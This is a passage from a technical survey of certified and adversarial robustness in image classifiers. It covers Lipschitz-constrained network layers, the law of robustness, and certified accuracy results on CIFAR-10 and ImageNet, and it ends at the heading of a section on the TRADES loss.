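The proof depends on inputs where the strong feature and the weak ones point to different labels. This happens in 5% of unaltered inputs, where the weak features are right, and in 95% of attacked inputs, where the strong feature is right. The two kinds of input look the same, so the classifier has to treat them alike. If it may err on only 1% of unaltered inputs, it can follow the strong feature in at most a fifth of these conflicts, so its accuracy under attack is at most 19%.

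More data or a better network cannot help here, but the conclusion depends heavily on the norm and the attack size. Changing 10,000 features by 0.06 each is a perturbation of ℓ2 length 6. Dividing the sum of the weak features by 100 gives a 1-Lipschitz score with mean 3y and standard deviation 1, which classifies 99.4% of inputs correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.5. A 1-Lipschitz network can therefore be both accurate and robust on the same data at the radii common in this field.

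Tsipras and colleagues found behaviour similar to the example in linear classifiers on MNIST. Ordinary training gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, robust training ignored them, and ordinary training on only the well-correlated pixels produced some robustness. This suggests that photographs may resemble the example too, but that needs to be tested directly, because deep networks on photographs differ greatly from linear classifiers of digits.

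### Distances between classes in image datasets

If images of different classes were closer than twice the attack size, no classifier could be robust on all of them. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured these distances in four datasets in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020). The table gives the smallest ℓ∞ distance from any image to a training image of another class, with colour values from 0 to 1. Restricted ImageNet is a subset of ImageNet's classes. The figures exclude a handful of duplicate or very noisy images in the last two datasets.

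| Dataset | From test images | From training images | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |

Yang and colleagues proved that a robust and accurate classifier exists whenever the classes are at least 2r apart, where r is the attack size. Every distance between classes is at least three times the attack size. Their classifier measures the distance from the input to the nearest point of each class and predicts the closest class. For a point of class y, the distance to y is zero and the distance to every other class is at least 2r. A perturbation shorter than r changes each distance by less than r, so y remains the closest class. Dividing these distances by r gives scores that each have a Lipschitz constant of 1/r.

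Huster and colleagues had proved much the same for any finite dataset. They also measured ℓ2 distances in CIFAR-10 and found that 95% of the images were at least 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, which would allow a certified radius of 2.29. The highest CRA at radius 1 in the preceding tables is 30.8%.

This argument is limited to finite sets of images whose labels are already known. Huster and colleagues warned that their function would probably do badly on new images. Yang and colleagues acknowledged that measured distances do not guarantee robust accuracy on the underlying distribution, but still expected high accuracy and robustness on the test sets.

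The example of Tsipras and colleagues shows that distances between sampled points of different classes can be misleading. In a sample of 50,000 points with 10,000 weak features, any two points of different classes would almost certainly be more than 4 apart in ℓ∞, over 60 times the attack size of 0.06. Yet no classifier is both accurate and robust on new points. The distances are large because two random points nearly always differ a lot in at least one of the many features.

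Human vision is better evidence that photographs permit both accuracy and robustness. Prach and Lampert make this argument in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), since people provide the labels and are not affected by small perturbations. Tsipras and colleagues had already replied that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because networks use fragile features that people ignore. On that view, human vision shows that robust accuracy can be high, but not that it can match the best ordinary accuracy.

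Yang and colleagues also estimated how fast trained networks' outputs change near individual images. Adversarial training, a variant called TRADES that balances accuracy against stable predictions, and robust self-training, which adds unlabelled images, produced the smoothest and most robust networks. Adversarial training therefore also imposes a kind of Lipschitz constraint, but only locally and without a guarantee.

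### The same decision boundary with a Lipschitz constant of 1

Béthune and colleagues answered Huster and colleagues by pointing out that a classifier's predictions do not depend on the scale of its scores. Any ordinary network has some Lipschitz constant L, and dividing its scores by L gives a 1-Lipschitz function with the same predictions, and therefore the same accuracy and true robustness.

They also proved a stronger result for any two-class classifier on a bounded set whose two regions are closed and therefore have a gap between them. There is a 1-Lipschitz function, the signed distance to a boundary (positive on one side and negative on the other), that has the correct sign throughout both regions and a gradient of length 1 almost everywhere. As an illustration, they trained a 1-Lipschitz network to reproduce the signed distance to a Koch snowflake, a jagged, almost fractal curve,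 until its mean error on a grid of 160,000 pixels fell below 1.

The signed distance gives the largest certificates that a given boundary allows, but the theorem does not guarantee that they are large, because the boundary may pass very close to the data. Brau and colleagues plotted the scores of two networks around one CIFAR-10 image. For an ordinary 56-layer residual network, the margin fell from 10.2 to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so a 1-Lipschitz network with the same boundary could certify the image to at most that radius. The 1-Lipschitz network they plotted certified it to a radius of about 0.24.

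The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the function. Computing the signed distance to the best boundary requires knowing that boundary, so a network has to learn the function from a loss, and the balance between accuracy and margin then depends on settings such as the temperature. Béthune and colleagues accept that this trade-off exists. They claim that at a given training accuracy, robustness can rise only up to a point, and that raising it further means accepting more errors.

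### ReLU residual networks and vector outputs

A 1-Lipschitz function may exist without any practical network being able to approximate it closely. Anil and colleagues had proved that GroupSort networks can approximate every 1-Lipschitz function with one output, but only with ∞-norm constraints on most of the weights. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb proved a similar result for ReLU in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, with all distances measured in ℓ2. Their residual layers are convex potential layers with ‖W‖ ≤ 1 and any step size τ from 0 to 2.

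The proof uses the same two conditions as that of Anil and colleagues, so the main step is to compute the larger of two functions f and g without breaking the constraint. Take a layer with a single neuron, weights (−1, 1)/√2, no bias and τ = 2. It turns the pair (f, g) into

(f + ReLU(g − f), g − ReLU(g − f)) = (max(f, g), min(f, g)).

A residual layer with one ReLU neuron can compute MaxMin, which sorts a pair of numbers in descending order, turning (−1, 2) into (2, −1). Plain ReLU stacks cannot do this without shrinking the signal. Murari and colleagues also showed that these residual networks can exactly represent every piecewise linear 1-Lipschitz function with one output, because such a function is a maximum of minimums of linear functions.

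This first theorem has a practical flaw. Its networks begin with a linear layer of unrestricted norm, and the theorem covers only those that are 1-Lipschitz as a whole. A second theorem removes the flaw by placing norm-constrained linear maps between the residual layers, so that every layer satisfies a simple constraint. The approximation then works with a fixed width and unlimited depth. Neither theorem gives the number of layers an image classifier would need.

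A classifier with many classes outputs a vector of scores. Murari and colleagues say that their first density result extends to vector-valued functions, but Brau and colleagues, writing in 2026, describe the vector case as unknown. The vector case is harder because approximating each score separately does not keep the whole vector 1-Lipschitz. If ten scores each change at rate 1 in the same input direction, the vector changes at rate √10.

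For certification alone, the results for one output are enough in principle. Suppose each class has its own 1-Lipschitz network that approximates the negative distance to that class. If the classes are 2r apart, the top two scores differ by about 2r. For separate scores, the certified radius is half this gap, or about r, which is the most that the data allow. The open question matters for the usual design, in which all the scores share their layers and one joint constraint.

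### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, related the Lipschitz constant to the size of the network. Their theorem concerns a model with p parameters and one output, trained on n examples with d input dimensions and noisy labels. Suppose the model fits the training labels more closely than the noise should allow, so that it has memorised some of the noise. Then, up to constants and logarithmic factors, its Lipschitz constant L satisfies

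L ≥ √(n·d / p).

To keep L near 1, the model needs about n·d parameters, many more than it needs just to fit the data.

The theorem assumes isoperimetry, meaning that an L-Lipschitz function of a random input is rarely far from its average. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, state the condition as a bound of 2·exp(−d·t²/(2cL²)) on the probability of a deviation of t or more, where c is a constant.

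In the simplest case, the labels are random 0s and 1s. The function is usually close to its average, so it cannot take both values often, and it takes one of them with probability at most about exp(−d/L²). Around n/2 examples have that label, so a given function fits them all with probability at most about exp(−n·d/(2L²)). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions. For one of them to fit, p must be at least of order n·d/L², which rearranges to the law.

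For CIFAR-10, n·d is about 154 million, in the range of the larger networks described earlier. But the condition above is meant for inputs of length about 1, and CIFAR-10 images are typically about 14 from their mean. A function that is 1-Lipschitz on the images therefore has a constant of about 14 on the theorem's scale, which lowers the estimate to under a million parameters. Photographs also do not fill all 3,072 dimensions evenly, so the law is not strong evidence that network size causes the lost accuracy.

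The constants in the universal law of robustness weaken it further. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) gives a version of the original theorem with explicit constants, which requires n·ε² to be at least 4,096·log(16/δ). Here n is the number of training examples, ε is how far the training error lies below the noise level, and δ is the permitted chance of failure. With 50,000 images and δ = 5%, ε must be at least 0.69. Since ε can't exceed the noise variance, which is at most 1, the theorem applies only when the labels are extremely noisy.

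Wu and colleagues dropped the isoperimetry assumption and obtained a lower bound on L of order n^(1/d) for any bounded data. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is about 1.004, so the number of images has almost no effect on the bound.

The law concerns the fit to training data, and Bubeck and Sellke left open how it relates to robustness on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) addresses this question. A perturbation of length ρ changes the output of an L-Lipschitz model by at most L·ρ. If the mean squared training error is e, such perturbations can therefore raise it to at most (√e + L·ρ)². On new data, no model can have an expected error below the noise variance.

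If the noise variance is 0.25, the training error is 0.04 and L·ρ is 0.1, the training error under attack is at most 0.09, but the error on new data is at least 0.25 even without an attack. A smooth model that memorises noise can therefore appear robust on its training data and still predict new data poorly.

More and colleagues then used this gap to derive a lower bound on L. The bound is still of order n^(1/d) for the whole class of Lipschitz functions, and it also depends on the perturbation size for functions with a small loss. The connection holds for models that fit noise, but the global bound is as weak for images as Wu and colleagues' bound.

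### Function class, optimization and sample size

In the random-label experiment of Béthune and colleagues, a 1-Lipschitz network memorised CIFAR-100 images and certified 91% of them at 36/255, which helps to separate the three causes. Real labels should be easier to fit than random ones, so neither the function class nor optimization prevents a network from fitting its training images with certificates at this radius. Most of the accuracy lost on test images must therefore come from generalization. The network certified only 19% of the images at 72/255, so fitting may still be a problem at larger radii.

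In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, Prach and Lampert constructed a family of data distributions for which a classifier with 100% robust accuracy always exists and a simple algorithm always learns a linear classifier with 100% ordinary accuracy. They used it to argue that these two facts do not guarantee that a robust classifier can be learned.

A robust classifier can need many more training examples than one that is accurate only on unperturbed inputs. Suppose the sign of one coordinate always gives the label, but the coordinate's magnitude is only 0.01. The other coordinates form one of a million well-separated patterns, whose labels follow no rule. A classifier can learn to use the small coordinate from a few examples, but an attacker can flip its sign. A robust classifier must learn the label of every pattern, and 50,000 training examples cover only about 5% of them.

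Béthune and colleagues developed a more optimistic theory of generalization for 1-Lipschitz classifiers that give no answer when the score is within a margin m of zero. The VC dimension of this family, the largest number of points it can label in every possible way, is finite and does not depend on the size of the network. They concluded that 1-Lipschitz networks can be arbitrarily large without overfitting, provided m is suitable. For CIFAR-sized images and m = 0.5, however, the VC dimension is above 10^3,000, so the theorem gives no useful estimate of how many training images are needed.

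Their experiments are more informative. They trained a network on between 2% and 100% of the CIFAR-10 training set at several temperatures t, multiplying the scores by τ = 1/t. When τ was small, training and validation accuracy stayed close together but levelled off early. When τ was large, the network could reach higher accuracy but needed more images to close the gap between them. The same network can therefore lose accuracy through underfitting or a lack of data, depending on the loss.

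Adversarially trained networks also generalize poorly. Yang and colleagues found large gaps between training and test accuracy, with and without attacks, for the three smoothest methods. They added dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, on two datasets. It narrowed the gaps for TRADES and robust self-training and improved test accuracy, robustness and smoothness. They concluded that current training methods, rather than the data, cause the trade-off.

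Tsipras and colleagues found evidence that a shortage of data does not fully explain the loss of accuracy. When they trained on small subsets, adversarial training sometimes improved accuracy on unaltered images, most clearly on MNIST. As the subsets grew, its accuracy fell below that of ordinary training, whereas a shortage of data alone would predict the opposite trend. The two findings are compatible if an ordinary network uses the extra images to learn fragile but predictive features, while a robust network needs many more images to compensate for not using those features.

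## Larger models, generated data and ImageNet, 2023–2026

More training images and larger networks both recovered some of the accuracy that certified networks lose, as expected if a shortage of data or capacity caused part of the loss. Between 2023 and 2026, certified robust accuracy (CRA) on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 rose from about 65% to over 80%, and researchers obtained the first deterministic certificates on ImageNet.

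### Seven layers under the same time limit

Papers that introduced new layers usually also changed the network's size, loss or training time, so their results don't show which layer is best. Prach, Brau and colleagues (2024), in *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared*, put seven layers into the same convolutional network, with MaxMin activations and the loss of Prach and Lampert. They compared the layers at equal training times (2, 10 or 24 hours on one A100 graphics processor) rather than equal numbers of passes through the data. They used four network widths, with 1.5 million to 100 million parameters. For each combination of layer, width and dataset, they tried 16 random settings of the learning rate and weight decay and kept the one with the highest CRA on held-out images.

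The table gives the best CRA (in per cent) at 36/255 that each layer reached at any width after 24 hours. Imagenette is a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images than those in the other datasets.

| Layer | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC | 66.3 | 34.9 | 21.2 | 78.4 |
| CPL | 65.2 | 33.2 | 20.3 | 82.4 |
| LOT | 64.6 | 32.5 | 21.9 | not given |
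| SLL | 62.8 | 30.5 | 18.8 | 78.0 |
| AOL | 61.5 | 31.4 | 21.0 | 79.9 |
| BCOP | 61.5 | 31.2 | 17.2 | 80.1 |
| Cayley | 61.1 | 30.5 | 19.5 | 75.8 |

The layers differ more in computation than in accuracy. CPL trained only slightly slower than an ordinary convolution and SOC took about three times as long, while Cayley, LOT and BCOP were much slower. The widest LOT network needed more than 80 gigabytes of memory. After training, AOL and BCOP run as fast as ordinary convolutions. Prach and colleagues recommend CPL for most purposes, SOC where computation is plentiful, and AOL or BCOP where prediction speed is crucial.

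Prach and colleagues explain the ranking mainly by how easily a signal passes through an untrained layer. CPL, SLL and SOC contain a residual connection, and AOL and LOT start as the identity, while BCOP and Cayley have neither property. SLL's results on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet do not fit this explanation well.

They found no sign that layers that can shrink the gradient, such as CPL and AOL, did worse than orthogonal ones. Trockman and Kolter had also doubted the value of exact orthogonality. However, the shrinkage compounds with depth, and the four network sizes differed only in width, so the comparison did not show how these layers would do in deeper networks. The second-largest networks usually did best, because the largest completed fewer passes through the training data in the 24 hours allowed.

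### Linear residual blocks and the EMMA loss

Kai Hu of Carnegie Mellon University led three of the projects that made certified networks larger. In the first, *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet*, Hu, Zou and colleagues (2023) looked for a residual block with a tight Lipschitz bound.

An ordinary residual block computes x + g(x), where g contains several layers. If g has Lipschitz constant K, the usual bound for the block is 1 + K. The block reaches this bound only if the input change that g stretches most also keeps its direction, which is unlikely in a space with many dimensions. For example, if g halves every vector and turns it by 90 degrees, the block stretches vectors by √1.25 ≈ 1.12, but the bound is 1.5. Over twelve such blocks, the true constant is at most 3.8 and the bound is 130.

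Their network, LiResNet, uses a single convolution for g:

r(x) = x + Conv(x).

The whole block is now linear. Adding 1 to the centre of the kernel for each channel's connection to itself gives a single convolution equivalent to the block, so power iteration can estimate the block's spectral norm directly. A MaxMin activation follows each block. The residual form doesn't expand what the block can represent, but it makes a deep network easier to train. On CIFAR-100, LiResNet's certified accuracy improved with depth, unlike that of networks with BCOP, SOC or Cayley layers.

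LiResNet uses the GloRo method of Leino and colleagues, which includes a bound on the network's Lipschitz constant in the loss instead of fixing the constant at 1. The original GloRo loss works less well with many classes, because its extra class depends on a single rival class, the one closest to overtaking the correct class. Lowering that rival's score can let another take its place. During the first 100 passes through Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, over 30% of the images had a different closest rival from one pass to the next, compared with about 10% on CIFAR-10.

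The new loss, Efficient Margin Maximization or EMMA, handicaps the correct class against every rival at once:

loss = −log( exp(F_y) / Σ_i exp(F_i + ε_i·K_i) ).

Here K_i bounds how fast the gap between the correct class y and rival i can change. The handicap uses ε_i = (F_y − F_i)/K_i, the radius already certified against that rival, limited to the range from 0 to the target ε. The handicap is zero for the correct class.

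For example, let the correct class score 5 and two rivals 4 and 1, with K_i = 10 and ε = 0.2. The certified radii are 0.1 and 0.4, and the limit lowers the second to 0.2. The loss adds 1 and 2 to the rivals' scores, which gives 5 and 3. The network can't yet be certified against the first rival at the target radius, so the loss raises that rival only to a tie with the correct class. It adds nothing to a rival that already outscores the correct class. The radius used in the loss therefore grows with the network's robustness until it reaches the target. Training treats ε_i as a constant when computing the gradient, so it can lower the loss by widening the gap between scores or by reducing K_i.

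LiResNet reached a certified robust accuracy (CRA) of 70.1% on CIFAR-10 and 35.0% on ImageNet at a perturbation radius of 36/255. Hu and colleagues describe the ImageNet result as the first from a fast deterministic method. Researchers usually test randomized smoothing on only 1% of the ImageNet validation images because certifying each one is slow.

### Cholesky layers and generated images

LiResNet stopped improving after about a dozen 512-channel blocks, although it still could not fit the CIFAR-10 training images completely. In *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness*, Hu, Leino and colleagues (2023) suspected that slight looseness in each block's bound multiplies with depth and over-constrains the network. To add capacity, they instead put eight fully connected layers of 2,048 neurons each, with about 34 million weights in total, at the end of the network.

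These layers are orthogonal. Given a free invertible matrix V, the program finds the lower triangular matrix L with LLᵀ = VVᵀ, known as the Cholesky factor, and sets

W = L⁻¹V.

Then WWᵀ = L⁻¹(LLᵀ)L⁻ᵀ = I. The Gram–Schmidt process gives the same W by taking the rows of V in order, removing each row's overlap with earlier rows, and rescaling it to length 1. If V has rows (3, 4) and (0, 5), L has rows (5, 0) and (4, 3), and W has rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The method is typically twice as fast as the Cayley transform. In the added layers, the program orthogonalizes I + V instead of V, so a layer with V = 0 passes its input through unchanged.

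The other addition was better synthetic data. A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images that resemble its training set, and one trained with class labels can generate images for a given label. The first LiResNet experiments had already used such images, but Hu and colleagues switched to a newer model whose images resembled CIFAR-10 more closely. They used an ordinary classifier to score how well each image matched its label and discarded the lowest-scoring 20%.

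The diffusion model was trained only on the normal CIFAR-10 training set, but the classifier used for filtering had been pretrained on 940 million other photographs. The filter therefore brings in some outside information, so the results are not strictly comparable with those of networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

The enlarged LiResNet reached 87.0% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and a CRA of 78.1% at 36/255. Without generated images, the figures were 81.0% and 69.8%, so the generated images accounted for most of the improvement over the first LiResNet. A shortage of images was therefore limiting even networks that could not fully fit their training set.

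In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) tested generated training data on four architectures. CRA on CIFAR-10 rose by up to 5.28 percentage points, to 69.05% at an ℓ2 radius of 36/255 and 41.78% when each colour value may change by up to 8 levels. Networks with a large gap between training and test accuracy gained the most. Generated images almost closed this gap, whether one, five or ten million were added. With the generated images, training for longer helped more than before, and so did removing dropout and similar measures against overfitting.

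More images do not help indefinitely. Brau and colleagues cite a measurement by Prach and Lampert in which each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about five points of CRA. Adding a million generated images to the original 50,000 is more than four doublings. At the same rate, this would add over 20 points, about four times the largest gain that Altstidl and colleagues found.

### Block reflectors and adaptive convolutions

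Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, proposed another orthogonal layer, BRO, and a network built from it, BRONet. The layer uses a free matrix V with fewer columns than rows:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ.

The product V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ is the projector P onto the span of V's columns, so W = I − 2P reverses the part of a vector in that space and leaves the rest unchanged. Since P² = P, applying W twice gives I − 4P + 4P = I, and because W is also symmetric, it is orthogonal. If V is the single column (1, 2), W has the rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6), which reverses (1, 2) and keeps (2, −1). The formula gives an exactly orthogonal matrix without iteration, and the matrix to invert, VᵀV, has only as many rows as V has columns.

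A single layer of this kind can represent reflections but not, for example, a quarter turn, which takes two reflections in succession. For convolutions, BRONet applies the formula at each frequency, as the Cayley layer does, so it needs Fourier transforms and complex numbers.

The accompanying logit-annealing loss reduces the incentive to widen a margin that is already well above the target. Brau and colleagues explain that this leaves more of the network's capacity for images without a certificate. Without generated data, BRONet had a CRA of 70.6% at 36/255 on CIFAR-10, less than a point above the enlarged LiResNet. At 108/255, it was slightly worse than LiResNet.

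The adaptive orthogonal convolution, Boissin and colleagues' revision of BCOP, can skip positions because it combines BCOP with the reshaped-kernel method. Reshaping does not normally produce an orthogonal convolution, because neighbouring patches overlap. If the layer moves by a full kernel width at each step, the patches do not overlap, and a kernel matrix with orthonormal rows gives a convolution with orthonormal rows. Block convolution then merges this layer with a BCOP kernel into one larger kernel.

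The Orthogonium library also includes revised versions of other layers. Its SOC layer needs three or four terms of the series instead of six. Boissin and colleagues tested each layer numerically and found that an activation from earlier work, a generalisation of MaxMin, lacked a factor of 1/√2 and therefore had a Lipschitz constant of √2. In a network with 20 such activations, the true constant could be up to 1,024 times the assumed one.

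### Attention and Lipschitz-constrained transformers

Many of the largest neural networks are transformers, which process an input as a sequence of vectors called tokens. For images, each token describes a patch. Their central operation, attention, replaces each token with a weighted average of all the tokens:

Att(x) = softmax( xW_Q W_Kᵀxᵀ / √d ) · xW_V.

The rows of x are the tokens, d is their dimension, and the W matrices are learned. The softmax converts the scores in each row into positive weights that add up to 1.

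Attention has no finite Lipschitz constant because the weights in its average depend on products of tokens. One example has three single-number tokens, t, −t and s, and all learned parameters equal to 1. When s = 0, all three scores for s are zero, so its output is the plain average of the tokens, which is also zero. A small increase in s raises the weight of t and lowers that of −t. The output changes at the rate (2t² + 1)/3, which is 1 for t = 1, 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100, and grows without bound as t increases.

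Researchers have altered attention to bound its Lipschitz constant. One version scores two tokens by the negative squared distance between their transformed values, which gives a finite bound, but the bound worsens as the sequence gets longer. LipsFormer (2023) compares tokens by the angle between them. Hu and colleagues tried Lipschitz versions of attention during the LiResNet project, but none had competitive certified accuracy. Brau and colleagues knew of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

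Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, showed how much accuracy a language model loses when its Lipschitz bound is small. They limited the norm of every weight matrix throughout training, divided the attention scores by d instead of √d, and replaced each residual sum with a weighted average. Dividing by d gives attention a bounded Lipschitz constant as long as the tokens stay bounded. They also removed layer normalization, which transformers normally need for stable training.

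Newhouse and colleagues trained a small transformer with a Lipschitz constant below 2 that correctly predicted 60% of the next tokens in Shakespeare's text. Their 145-million-parameter model, trained on general internet text with a Lipschitz bound of 10, correctly predicted 21.2% of tokens, compared with 39.4% for an unconstrained model. To match the unconstrained model, they had to let the bound rise to 10^264.

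That bound is probably extremely loose. In a test on 393,000 tokens, the largest value inside the constrained model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the unconstrained one. But a certificate has to rely on the bound, and dividing any margin by 10^264 gives a radius too small to be useful. The bounds also apply to the average size of a token's entries, so they are not directly comparable with ℓ2 bounds for images.

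### LipNeXt

Hu and colleagues designed LipNeXt to scale to the size of large transformers without attention. Each block uses orthogonal matrices to mix the channels at every position, then shifts some channels to neighbouring positions.

Most earlier layers compute an orthogonal matrix from a free one, but LipNeXt updates the orthogonal matrix X itself. An ordinary gradient step would destroy its orthogonality, so the optimiser takes the gradient G of the loss with respect to X and keeps only the skew-symmetric part of XᵀG. The other part would stretch some directions. In its simplest form, the update is

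X ← X · exp(−η·A), with A = (XᵀG − GᵀX)/2,

where η is the step size. As in SOC, the exponential guarantees orthogonality. But SOC has to compute the exponential of a whole layer's parameters, whereas LipNeXt needs only that of one small step. A few terms of the series are therefore enough:

| Norm of the step Δ | Approximation of exp(Δ) |
|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | I + Δ + Δ²/2 |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | also Δ³/6 |
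| 0.25 to 1 | also Δ⁴/24 |
| 1 or more | full exponential |

The remaining errors are tiny but can accumulate. For a rotation by 0.03 radians in two dimensions, the first formula enlarges every vector by about one part in ten million. If all the errors added up over 10,000 steps, the matrix would stretch vectors by 0.1%. A network with 32 blocks, each of which applies three orthogonal matrices, could then exceed its assumed Lipschitz constant by about 10%. To prevent this, the program resets every X to the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the data, by computing the singular value decomposition and setting all the singular values to 1.

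LipNeXt also adapts Lookahead, a method that steadies training by regularly averaging the current weights with those from several steps earlier. Because the average of two orthogonal matrices is generally not orthogonal, LipNeXt instead adds up the small steps since the last average, returns to the earlier matrix and applies half the total. On CIFAR-10, removing the reset lowered the CRA at 36/255 from 73.2% to 72.3%, and removing Lookahead lowered it to 72.4%.

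This optimiser works for matrices but not for convolution kernels, for which Brau and colleagues know of no equivalent. LipNeXt therefore moves information between positions with fixed shifts. One sixteenth of the channels move one position up, another sixteenth down, and the same shares left and right, wrapping around at the edges. The remaining three quarters stay in place. An orthogonal matrix R mixes the channels before the shift S, and its transpose undoes the mixing afterwards, so a block computes

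Z = σ( M·Rᵀ·S(R(X + p)) + b ).

Here X is the block's input, M is a second orthogonal matrix, σ is the activation, b is a bias, and p is a learned number for each position in the image, which gives the network information about location.

Hu and colleagues justify the shifts with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wraparound preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Their proof has a gap, and the claim fails when the kernel is as wide as the image. On a signal of three values, for example, the kernel (2/3, 2/3, −1/3) also preserves length. The claim holds for the small kernels used in practice. In one dimension, a convolution preserves length only if shifted copies of its kernel are perpendicular. A small kernel with two or more nonzero entries violates this condition, because some shift makes only its first and last nonzero entries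 overlap, and their product is not zero.

Hu and colleagues accurately describe the computation as convolution-free, but RᵀSR is mathematically an orthogonal convolution with a cross-shaped 3-by-3 kernel, made from projectors like those in BCOP. Without shifts, the CRA fell to 53.6%. Shifting all the channels gave 67.4%, possibly because no channel then retained information about its original position.

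The activation, β-Abs, takes the absolute value of a fraction β of the channels and leaves the others unchanged. Like MaxMin, it preserves the length of the gradient. With β = 1/2, it can compute the same function as MaxMin when placed between orthogonal matrices. For the pair (−1, 2), a 45-degree rotation gives (−2.12, 0.71), taking the absolute value of the first entry gives (2.12, 0.71), and rotating back gives (2, −1), the original pair in descending order. Among the values tested, β = 3/4 worked best, but the CRA at 36/255 varied by only 0.7 points across β = 1/2, 3/4 and 1.

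Because these operations are simple and numerically stable, LipNeXt trains in a 16-bit number format. This is fast, but it makes the certificate depend on rounding during training as well. LiResNet sometimes overflowed in this format, and BRONet can't make full use of it because it uses complex numbers. A LipNeXt network with one billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through ImageNet on eight H100 processors, compared with 10.5 minutes for a BRONet with 86 million.

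The scaling tests used 400 ImageNet classes and a radius of 1. With 32 blocks, each step in width roughly doubled the number of parameters:

| Width | Unaltered | CRA, 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 40.5 | 22.9 |
| 1,456 | 43.5 | 24.5 |
| 2,048 | 45.8 | 26.2 |
| 2,896 | 48.5 | 28.2 |
| 4,096 | 51.7 | 30.0 |

Each doubling added between 1.6 and 2.0 points of CRA, with no sign of levelling off. Depth had a clearer limit. At width 2,048, CRA rose from 22.4% with 8 blocks to 26.9% with 64, but was 26.8% with 128. Among models with one billion parameters, 32 blocks gave the highest CRA.

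### Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The next table gives CIFAR-10 results in per cent. The LiResNet rows refer to the enlarged network with Cholesky layers.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Unaltered | CRA, 36/255 | CRA, 72/255 | CRA, 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL, largest | 136M | no | 71.6 | 64.0 | 56.4 | 49.0 |
| LiResNet | 83M | no | 81.0 | 69.8 | 56.3 | 42.9 |
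| BRONet | 68M | no | 81.6 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 42.5 |
| LipNeXt | 64M | no | 81.5 | 71.2 | 59.2 | 45.9 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | no | 85.0 | 73.2 | 58.8 | 43.3 |
| LiResNet | 83M | yes | 87.0 | 78.1 | 66.6 | 53.5 |
| BRONet | 68M | yes | 87.2 | 78.3 | 67.4 | 54.5 |
| LipNeXt | 256M | yes | 88.2 | 79.2 | 68.0 | 54.9 |
| LipNeXt | 512M | yes | 92.7 | 81.7 | 68.6 | 55.8 |

Generated data made the largest difference, raising BRONet's CRA by 7.7 points at 36/255 and 12.0 points at 108/255. Without it, quadrupling LipNeXt's size improved accuracy on unaltered images but lowered the CRA at 108/255 by 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues attribute this to robust overfitting, in which a network becomes robust on its training images but less so on new ones. With generated data, doubling LipNeXt from 256 to 512 million parameters improved every figure.

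The choice of layer mattered less. In tests by Lai and colleagues with generated data, networks built with seven different Lipschitz methods all had a certified robust accuracy between 76.4% and 78.3% at a perturbation radius of 36/255.

The largest LipNeXt network comes within a few percentage points of the roughly 95% accuracy that ordinary networks reach on unaltered CIFAR-10 images. A Lipschitz constant of 1 therefore does not force a large loss of accuracy on this dataset, although the comparison is uneven because the ordinary networks were smaller and trained without generated data.

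On ImageNet, Hu and colleagues trained separate LipNeXt networks for the two radii. Each cell gives accuracy on unaltered images, followed by CRA.

| Network | Parameters | Generated data | Trained for 36/255 | Trained for 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet, first version | 51M | no | 45.6 / 35.0 | 18.8 / 14.2 |
| LiResNet, enlarged | 83M | yes | 49.0 / 38.3 | not given |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3 / 37.6 | not given |
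| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3 / 40.7 | not given |
| LipNeXt | 1B | no | 55.9 / 40.3 | 40.2 / 21.1 |
| LipNeXt | 2B | no | 57.0 / 41.2 | 41.0 / 22.4 |

The same ℓ2 radius allows less change per colour value in a larger image. If spread evenly across a 224-by-224 colour photograph, a perturbation of length 36/255 changes each value by less than 0.1 on the 0–255 scale, and one of length 1 changes each value by about 0.66.

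LipNeXt's advantage is clearest at radius 1, where its CRA is eight points higher than LiResNet's, though it has about 40 times as many parameters. At 36/255, the two-billion-parameter LipNeXt is only half a point ahead of a BRONet that is less than a twentieth of its size but was trained with generated data. LipNeXt used no generated data on ImageNet, so these results do not show how much combining the two would raise CRA.

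## Adversarial training from 2018 to 2026

Larger networks and generated images improved adversarial training too. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy under PGD when each colour value could change by up to 8 levels, a radius of 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. By 2024, the best networks had about 75% accuracy at the same radius under AutoAttack, a stronger test. A new loss and earlier stopping added roughly the first ten points, and most of the rest came with more images and computation.

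### The TRADES loss

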